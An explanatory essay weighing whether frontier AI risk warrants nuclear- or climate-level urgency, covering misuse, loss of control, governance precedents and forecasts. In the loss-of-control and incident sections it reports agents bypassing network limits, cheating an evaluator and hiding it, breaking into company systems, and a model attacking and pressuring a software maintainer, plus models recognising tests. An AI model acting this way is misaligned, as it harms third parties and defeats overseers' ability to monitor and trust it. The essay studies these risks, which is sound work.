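# Should Governments Treat Frontier AI Risk as Urgently as Nuclear War or Climate Change?

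## Background: frontier AI, the risks in question, and the nuclear and climate agreements

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, including those that developers are about to build. Since 2023, some scientists, company heads and national leaders have argued that such models could cause a catastrophe, and that governments should give this risk the same kind of international attention as nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Critics reply that the danger is overstated, that it is too early to act on it, or that the comparison is misleading. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because "AI risk" covers several different dangers and the nuclear and climate agreements work in different ways.

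### Frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the first international summit on AI safety, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the best models of the day. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as reading X-rays or recommending films. Which models count as frontier AI changes as the best models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is nowhere near it now, and the definition also covers models that nobody has yet built, which most of the argument is about. Officials also left room for some narrow systems because they could not know how general the riskiest future systems would be.

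Developers train a frontier AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They feed enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The resulting model often works very well, but its developers cannot fully predict or control what it will do. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt it.

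The strongest models of late 2026 can do original work at the top of some fields. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had verified every step.

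Models also work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this ability by how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, gave an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. At this rate, descriptions of what AI cannot do quickly become outdated, including some published earlier in 2026.

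### Misuse and loss of control

For the 2023 summit, the UK government focused on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but insisted that it did not mean to play those problems down. The two categories are still discussed together. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) includes a statement by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the AI acts "on its own" or malicious people use it. In this debate, a catastrophe is an event that kills very many people or ruins their lives. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

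Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The example that worries governments most is someone without laboratory training using AI to release a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems can already provide expert-level details about pathogens and laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than showing that the models would help. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. Warnings have since become firmer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review from November, cites an international expert consensus that AI's improving performance at tasks such as pathogen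 design is reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

Cyberattacks are the other standard case of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, which makes every kind of misuse harder to prevent. Anyone can then run a copy outside the developer's supervision, the safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

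Loss of control is harder to pin down. In 2023 the UK government offered barely a definition, only a reference to risks from advanced systems that people would want to see "aligned with our values and intentions". Bengio and colleagues are more exact: one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, forty experts whom the General Assembly appointed, and it sets the bar lower. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control means that people cannot count on being able to direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. A system that evaded its operators for a week before they managed to shut it down might well count under the panel's definition. It would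 probably not count under the other, unless shutting it down had been ruinously expensive. The core is the same in both: AI systems act against human intentions, and people can no longer correct or stop them. (Bengio chairs the team behind the first definition and co-chairs the panel behind the second, so nobody should treat the two as wholly independent opinions.)

The usual account of how people could lose control of an AI system starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people want from it. The system need not be conscious or hate anyone. Developers train a model on something they can measure, which is often a poor stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate. For a severe loss of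 control, a misaligned system would also need the ability to get around its overseers, and people would have to run it with enough access to do damage.

A small but concrete example comes from 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July those agents bypassed restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, all without a human directing the individual steps.

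People stopped the agents, so this was not a loss of control in the severe sense. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that neglect of basic cybersecurity practices was part of the explanation. More seriously, it found that agents trained with today's methods can end up with goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe case is, or to treat that uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in charge. Earlier in the year, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and showed the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms, in laboratory settings, but the second claim is now out of date.

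Misuse and loss of control can overlap. For example, someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. The distinction is still useful because the two dangers need different remedies. Keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them helps prevent misuse, but it does very little about a model that misbehaves while its own developer is using it.

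### The agreements to which people compare AI

The nuclear comparison usually refers to two institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which states began signing in 1968, gave the agency most of its inspection work. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being, but agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear power.

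IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit the sites, measure the stocks, install seals and cameras, and take samples. If the declared and measured amounts do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" have this system in mind, but it has well-known gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The inspectors also do not police the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. The main limits on those arsenals came from separate treaties between Washington and Moscow.

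The climate agreements are looser than the nuclear ones. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, nearly every state accepted the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, without binding itself to specific emissions cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added the goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. It is legally required to submit a target but not to meet it. Governments rely on publicity and pressure from one another to get the targets met.

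The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is older than both agreements. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988 to tell governments what the science shows. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, but the IPCC does no research of its own. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes the wording cautious but also hard for any government to disown later. Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" would create a similar shared scientific assessment and do not involve inspection.

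The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is often cited as a successful international agreement. It protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Chemists had found that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. Governments agreed on a timetable for cutting production of the gases, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and soon created a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member state has now joined, production of the original target chemicals has nearly ended, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the protocol sets common limits that members must meet.

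### The statement of May 2023 and the call for a summit

The comparison between AI risk and nuclear war entered politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signed statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". The organisers kept it short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted those who shared the concern to discover how many others did.

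The statement was newsworthy because of who signed it. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of the three companies then leading the field: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, as did people who had worked on nuclear or climate risks, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook and a large AI developer, had signed.

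People have relied heavily on this sentence, but it commits its signatories to rather little. It gives no probability or date and proposes no treaty, agency or law. It does not mention misuse or loss of control, so two people could sign it with entirely different disasters in mind. It also omits climate change, although climate experts were among the signatories. The word "alongside" groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it equal to them.

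The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger that the signatories had not made. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, went further, saying that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that the dangers of future AI called for "the same level of effort". Many signatories may well agree with Hendrycks, but we cannot infer that from their signing the statement.

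Eight days later, on 7 June, the comparison appeared in a government announcement. While Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was in Washington to meet President Biden, his office announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street in May. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases the experts' statement of the week before as a warning that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". The signatories had written about priorities and did not say how AI might do harm. The announcement also promotes British industry, with figures for the country's AI sector and the news that the American data company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters.

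Later that summer the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* announced that the summit would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Officials planned for around 100 participants from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

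## What it means to treat AI risk as urgently as nuclear war or climate change

When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the international community must regulate it now, "just as with the atom back then" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His comparison can be read as making four claims: that AI could do harm of a similar size to nuclear weapons; that governments need to act as soon as they did over the bomb, or as soon as they should have; that no state can handle the danger alone; and that the kind of institution that governs the atom would work for AI too.

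Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often base the comparison on how much harm each technology could do. But similar harm does not imply similar remedies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the two technologies resemble each other in their consequences but not in their physics: a bomb needs rare materials and complex industrial plants, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its weights are released or leaked.

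### Four claims that can come apart

Suppose astronomers found an asteroid several kilometres across that would hit the Earth in eighty years. It could kill more people than a nuclear war, so the claim about size would be true, but the other three would probably be false. Starting work a year late would do little harm. A single country with a good space programme could try to push the asteroid aside without anyone's agreement. The United States changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. One this big would be far harder to move, but there would be eighty years to do it. Inspections like those used for nuclear weapons would not help, because there would be nothing to inspect.

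Timing matters most in a pandemic, because a two-week delay at the start can let a virus spread beyond control. A pandemic can still do much less harm than a nuclear war. The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed some hundreds of thousands of people. International cooperation helps a great deal, but a remote island can do a lot without it. New Zealand kept Covid-19 almost entirely out for more than a year by closing its border, although it later relied on vaccines from abroad. A system for catching states that divert uranium would not have helped against swine flu, which came from pigs.

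States had to solve ozone loss together because the gases responsible spread through the whole atmosphere. A country that gave them up alone would still have lost its ozone if the others had kept using them. But the harm, mainly skin cancer, eye disease and damaged crops, built up over decades, so a few months' delay mattered much less than it does in an epidemic. Governments also phased out the gases without nuclear-style inspectors.

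Cases where only the claim about institutions is true are harder to find, but smallpox comes close. Officially, the virus survives in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, and the World Health Organization inspects both. This is roughly the nuclear method, which suits dangerous material kept in known places. But no deadline is approaching, vaccination would probably keep an outbreak far smaller than a nuclear war, and a rich country can stockpile enough vaccine for its whole population without a treaty.

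### Severity, probability, urgency and priority

Severity is how bad an event would be, and probability is how likely it is to happen. Urgency is how much would be lost by waiting to act. Priority is how much limited money and attention a problem should get relative to other problems. People mix up these terms in everyday speech. *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?* (Wilson and Orlove, 2019) distinguishes calling climate change a "catastrophe", which describes its magnitude, from calling it urgent, which describes time pressure. It also notes that opportunities, as well as threats, can be urgent.

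The usual way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × harm

A 1% chance of a million deaths gives an expected harm of 10,000 deaths. This is useful for comparing dangers, but it is not enough for deciding what to do about them. A government also needs to know how much of the risk its efforts could remove:

expected harm avoided = probability × harm × share of the risk that effort can remove

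The share of harm that action can prevent may shrink over time as opportunities to act disappear. The additional harm from waiting is therefore the harm that acting now would prevent, minus the harm that the same action would prevent later.

In a hypothetical example, danger A has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, and danger B has a 1% chance of killing the same number. Neither can occur in the next ten years. A prevention programme for A would halve the risk whether it began now or in ten years. A programme for B would also halve the risk if it began now, but would reduce it by only a tenth if it began in ten years.

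| Invented figures | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 100 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths avoided by acting now | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths avoided by acting in ten years | 5 million | 100,000 |
| Cost of waiting ten years, in expected deaths | 0 | 400,000 |

Danger B is more urgent, although its expected harm is only a tenth as large as A's. A government that can afford one programme per decade should start with B and then turn to A, because that order avoids 5.5 million expected deaths and the opposite order avoids 5.1 million. But if it could only ever afford one programme, it should choose A. So someone could believe that climate change will do more harm than AI and still want governments to deal with AI first, because the chance to influence AI may close sooner.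 Someone could also think that AI is the worst danger of all and see no reason to hurry.

Some climate scientists have put time into the formula itself. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is probability, D is damage, τ (tau) is the time needed to react, and T is the time left to prevent the bad outcome. If τ is larger than T, people have lost control of whether it happens. Lenton and colleagues thought this might already be true of some climate tipping points, since reaching net zero emissions would take at least thirty years and the time left might be close to zero.

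As T approaches zero, E grows without limit, so a disaster that nobody can prevent any longer counts as the greatest emergency under the formula. Lenton and colleagues partly answer this problem by pointing out that people may still control how fast the damage accumulates. In general, though, a high score is a reason to act only if action can still reduce the risk.

For AI, τ would be the time governments need to agree on and enforce limits, and T the time before it is too late for those limits to work. Nobody knows T, and τ looks long. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that deadline, they would still have to enforce the framework. Over that year, at the pace METR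 measured that month, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete would grow about tenfold.

A problem's priority also depends on how many other people are working on it. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, often rank problems by importance, tractability (how much difference effort makes) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). In the online discussion *How to factor urgency when comparing problems*, one contributor suggests counting urgency as a kind of neglectedness. If a problem can wait, other people will probably start working on it eventually, but if it is urgent, too few may do so in time.

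A higher probability of disaster can make a problem a lower priority. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) models how this happens. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, preventing extinction in this one achieves less than it seems to, because humanity may well die out in the next. The case for prevention recovers if the risk is high now but will later fall very low. This matters most to people whose argument rests on the value of a very long future, and anyone mainly concerned with people alive today can ignore it.

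### The urgency claim as an argument

The claim that frontier AI risk deserves a coordinated international response as urgent as those to nuclear or climate risk needs four premises:

1. A catastrophe from frontier AI is possible, and likely enough to matter.
2. Waiting for proof would cost too much.
3. States must act together, because separate national measures would leave too much of the danger in place.
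4. Joint action would help more than it harms or displaces.

Together these premises support urgent joint action. Calling AI risk "as urgent as" nuclear war or climate change also requires that waiting be about as harmful as it is in those cases. The phrase cannot set an exact standard, because a nuclear crisis may give leaders minutes to act, while climate policy runs over decades. It makes more sense to read it as a demand for comparable political attention, money and diplomatic effort. None of the premises requires AI to be as destructive as a nuclear war, or governments to build an inspection agency.

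Afina and Lewis (2023) disputed premise 1 in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a London think tank. They wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. How much the evidence has changed since then is an empirical question, and estimates of the probability still vary enormously. The premise also claims less than critics sometimes suppose. It is about catastrophe, so an argument that AI will not cause human extinction does not refute it.

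People who think it is too early dispute Premise 2. Afina and Lewis wanted governments to consider the wider risks step by step as evidence came in. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general reason for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people see distant dangers poorly, so early research may go into the wrong problem and be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he made exceptions for work that takes many stages and for building general resources, such as political influence, that people can redirect when the danger becomes clearer. Creating an international institution might well fall under both exceptions.

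By 2026 Ord was warning against waiting. In *Broad Timelines*, he imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot carry on as normal just because it may well not erupt. Ord expects uncertainty about when AI will transform the world to last until the transformation is upon us, when only crude responses will be left. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the danger but wants to wait for certainty about the date. It will not persuade someone who rejects premise 1, because the mayor starts with a probability that experts have agreed on.

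The American objection is to joint action, which brings in premises 3 and 4. At the Security Council meeting in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". Someone could take those worries seriously and still agree with Kratsios, for instance because they trust national regulators or expect a global body to do more harm than good. Guterres has made a modest case for cooperation. According to Xinhua, he thinks countries should be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that they can learn from each other and not face the same dangers alone. Sharing reports is much easier than agreeing on limits. Whether countries also need limits depends partly on whether the trouble comes from one careless state or from a race between several.

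Premise 4 draws the most varied objections. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that the field could recommend measures that do humanity net harm. It calls this "response risk" and says history has many precedents. Afina and Lewis object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

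The language of urgency can do damage. Wilson and Orlove reviewed research on decisions under time pressure and concluded that the pressure changes how much information people use and which options they consider, for better or worse depending on who is deciding. They also expect talk of a climate crisis to polarise people, especially if nobody tells them what they can do about it. Governments could reasonably worry about the same effect with AI. Still, these harms should be weighed against the harm avoided, and if a catastrophe is at all likely, a good deal of distraction might be worth accepting.

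Some criticism of the nuclear comparison doesn't dispute any of the four premises. In *Today's AI Threat*, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) agree that advances in AI demand urgent policy responses. But they object to comparing AI risk to a sudden nuclear attack, and prefer the comparison to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. They expect AI to cause harm in a similar way, by disrupting one system after another in a complex and uncertain sequence. If they are right, governments should prepare just as soon, but for a series of disruptions instead of a single sudden disaster.

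### Priority does not settle the choice of institution

Afina and Lewis say that an AI version of the IAEA would fail because uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can measure, and software does not. Even if they are right, this rules out only one way of managing AI risk and doesn't show how serious the risk is. They also doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence, but they argue for that separately, and they still want an international body for AI, similar to the IPCC. For approving individual products, they suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale.

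Nuclear history can also be useful to people who do not want to copy nuclear institutions. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed use it to warn about what failed, and others take from it a vocabulary for describing rivalry between great powers. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

It is equally a mistake to assume that making AI risk a priority means governing it on a particular model. The one-sentence statement of 2023 called for making the risk a global priority but named no institution. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Those precedents are good evidence against fatalism, but they don't point to a single model, because the world governs nuclear weapons and infectious diseases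 in very different ways.

Guterres made a similar appeal to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Airlines follow common international standards that national authorities enforce, most medicines need approval from national or regional regulators, and IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants in most countries. These systems differ, and his comparison leaves open which one governments should copy for AI.

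## How severe and how likely a catastrophe from AI is

The case for urgency assumes that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that this is likely enough to matter. No such catastrophe has happened, so the argument for this assumption depends on a chain of steps. Researchers have observed some of these steps and have to guess at the rest.

### The steps to mass harm

For AI to enable a catastrophic biological attack, someone must want to kill a great many people, and AI must give them an ability they could not get from textbooks, a search engine or a hired expert. They must then obtain the materials and do the laboratory work without being stopped, and the disease must spread faster than health authorities can contain it. Very few people have both the training to make such a weapon and the wish to use it. If AI could replace the training, many more people could pose a threat.

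To kill large numbers of people with a cyberattack, attackers would have to break into systems that people cannot live without, such as power or water supplies, disable many of them at once, and keep them down for weeks while engineers tried to restore them. No known cyberattack has come close to doing this.

For loss of control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put a probability on each step. Rose Hadshar lists the first four in an account of a forecasting tournament that she wrote with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. In plainer words than Carlsmith's, they are:

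1. By 2070, developers can afford to build systems that outdo people at important work, make plans, and understand what power over people would gain them: 65%.
2. If so, companies and governments have strong reasons to use such systems: 80%.
3. If so, a system that never grabs power against its makers' wishes is much harder to build than one that merely looks good enough to use: 40%.
4. If so, some of the systems in use do grab power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.

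Multiplying these gives the chance that all four come true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Carlsmith then accounts for the further steps from a trillion-dollar disaster to humanity permanently losing power, which lower the probability to about 5%. He later raised this to more than 10%. The arithmetic makes it easy to see where people disagree. For example, someone who accepts every number except the third, and puts that at 4%, gets 1.4% for the trillion-dollar disaster.

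Participants in the tournament argued over similar steps. According to Hadshar, the doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system would have many possible means and might need to succeed only once. Remote populations are a good argument against extinction, but they hardly count against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some thought the danger would deter people, others that the gain in efficiency would be too tempting.

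### Evidence from trials and incidents

Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and they were mostly right at the time. Researchers have since found evidence on several of the steps, some of which supports the case for such a risk and some of which weakens it.

The most reassuring result is from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a core set of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the ordinary internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the set, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. This is more informative than a written test of what a model knows, because sceptics expect amateurs to get stuck on hands-on work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial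 could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models also dated from mid-2025 and are now well behind the frontier.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* leaves the question open. Developers' own tests could not rule out such help, but Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes substantial uncertainty about how much it adds to the real-world risk.

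The news on loss of control has been worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a simple failure to recognise harm does not explain what it did. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

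Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests, and the attack rate alone cannot show which. Bengio and colleagues report more generally that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

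In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's assessment that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but much less so about later models, because a safety case that rests on limited ability gets weaker as models improve.

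These findings and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents earlier in the year mostly concern the middle of the chain. Nobody has yet seen an AI system that people could not stop, or one that killed large numbers of people.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 for the AI Impacts project. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. A random subset estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

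About 68% of these researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of the optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The answers depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked another random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, double the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

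Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the one that gave a median of 5%. The median before the event was around 50%, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample. Technical experts have not necessarily thought much about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

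AI researchers are not especially good at forecasting their own field either. In 2023, their combined forecast was that AI would need 27 years to become able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later.

The best source for comparing AI with nuclear weapons is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. The institute could not pay them for being right about 2100, so it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity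 (about 800 million people today) within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The AI figures in the table are from Hadshar, and the nuclear ones are from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Median forecast, October 2022 | AI: superforecasters | AI: AI experts | Nuclear: superforecasters | Nuclear: nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
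| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1.83% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Only the superforecasters' columns show the same people's views of both dangers. The expert columns compare about 30 AI specialists with 13 nuclear specialists, and each group may be inclined to take its own subject seriously. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. This makes sense if a nuclear war would leave survivors in the southern hemisphere, while a hostile AI might keep searching for any survivors. By 2030, they thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe.

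The experts and superforecasters made very different forecasts for AI, and months of argument did little to close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The choice of experts probably matters too, since worry about AI is common among effective altruists. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter quotes its finding that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

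In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute again tried to narrow the disagreement over AI risk, this time with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not cause the gap. The groups also largely agreed about the technology, with both giving roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

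The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They disagreed largely about when AI would become the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

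The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether METR or a similar body would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Incidents like those of 2026 should therefore move the sceptics somewhat, but probably won't settle the argument.

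Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% probability to what happened, and the AI experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions that had an answer, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to people's views of long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are also right about catastrophe.

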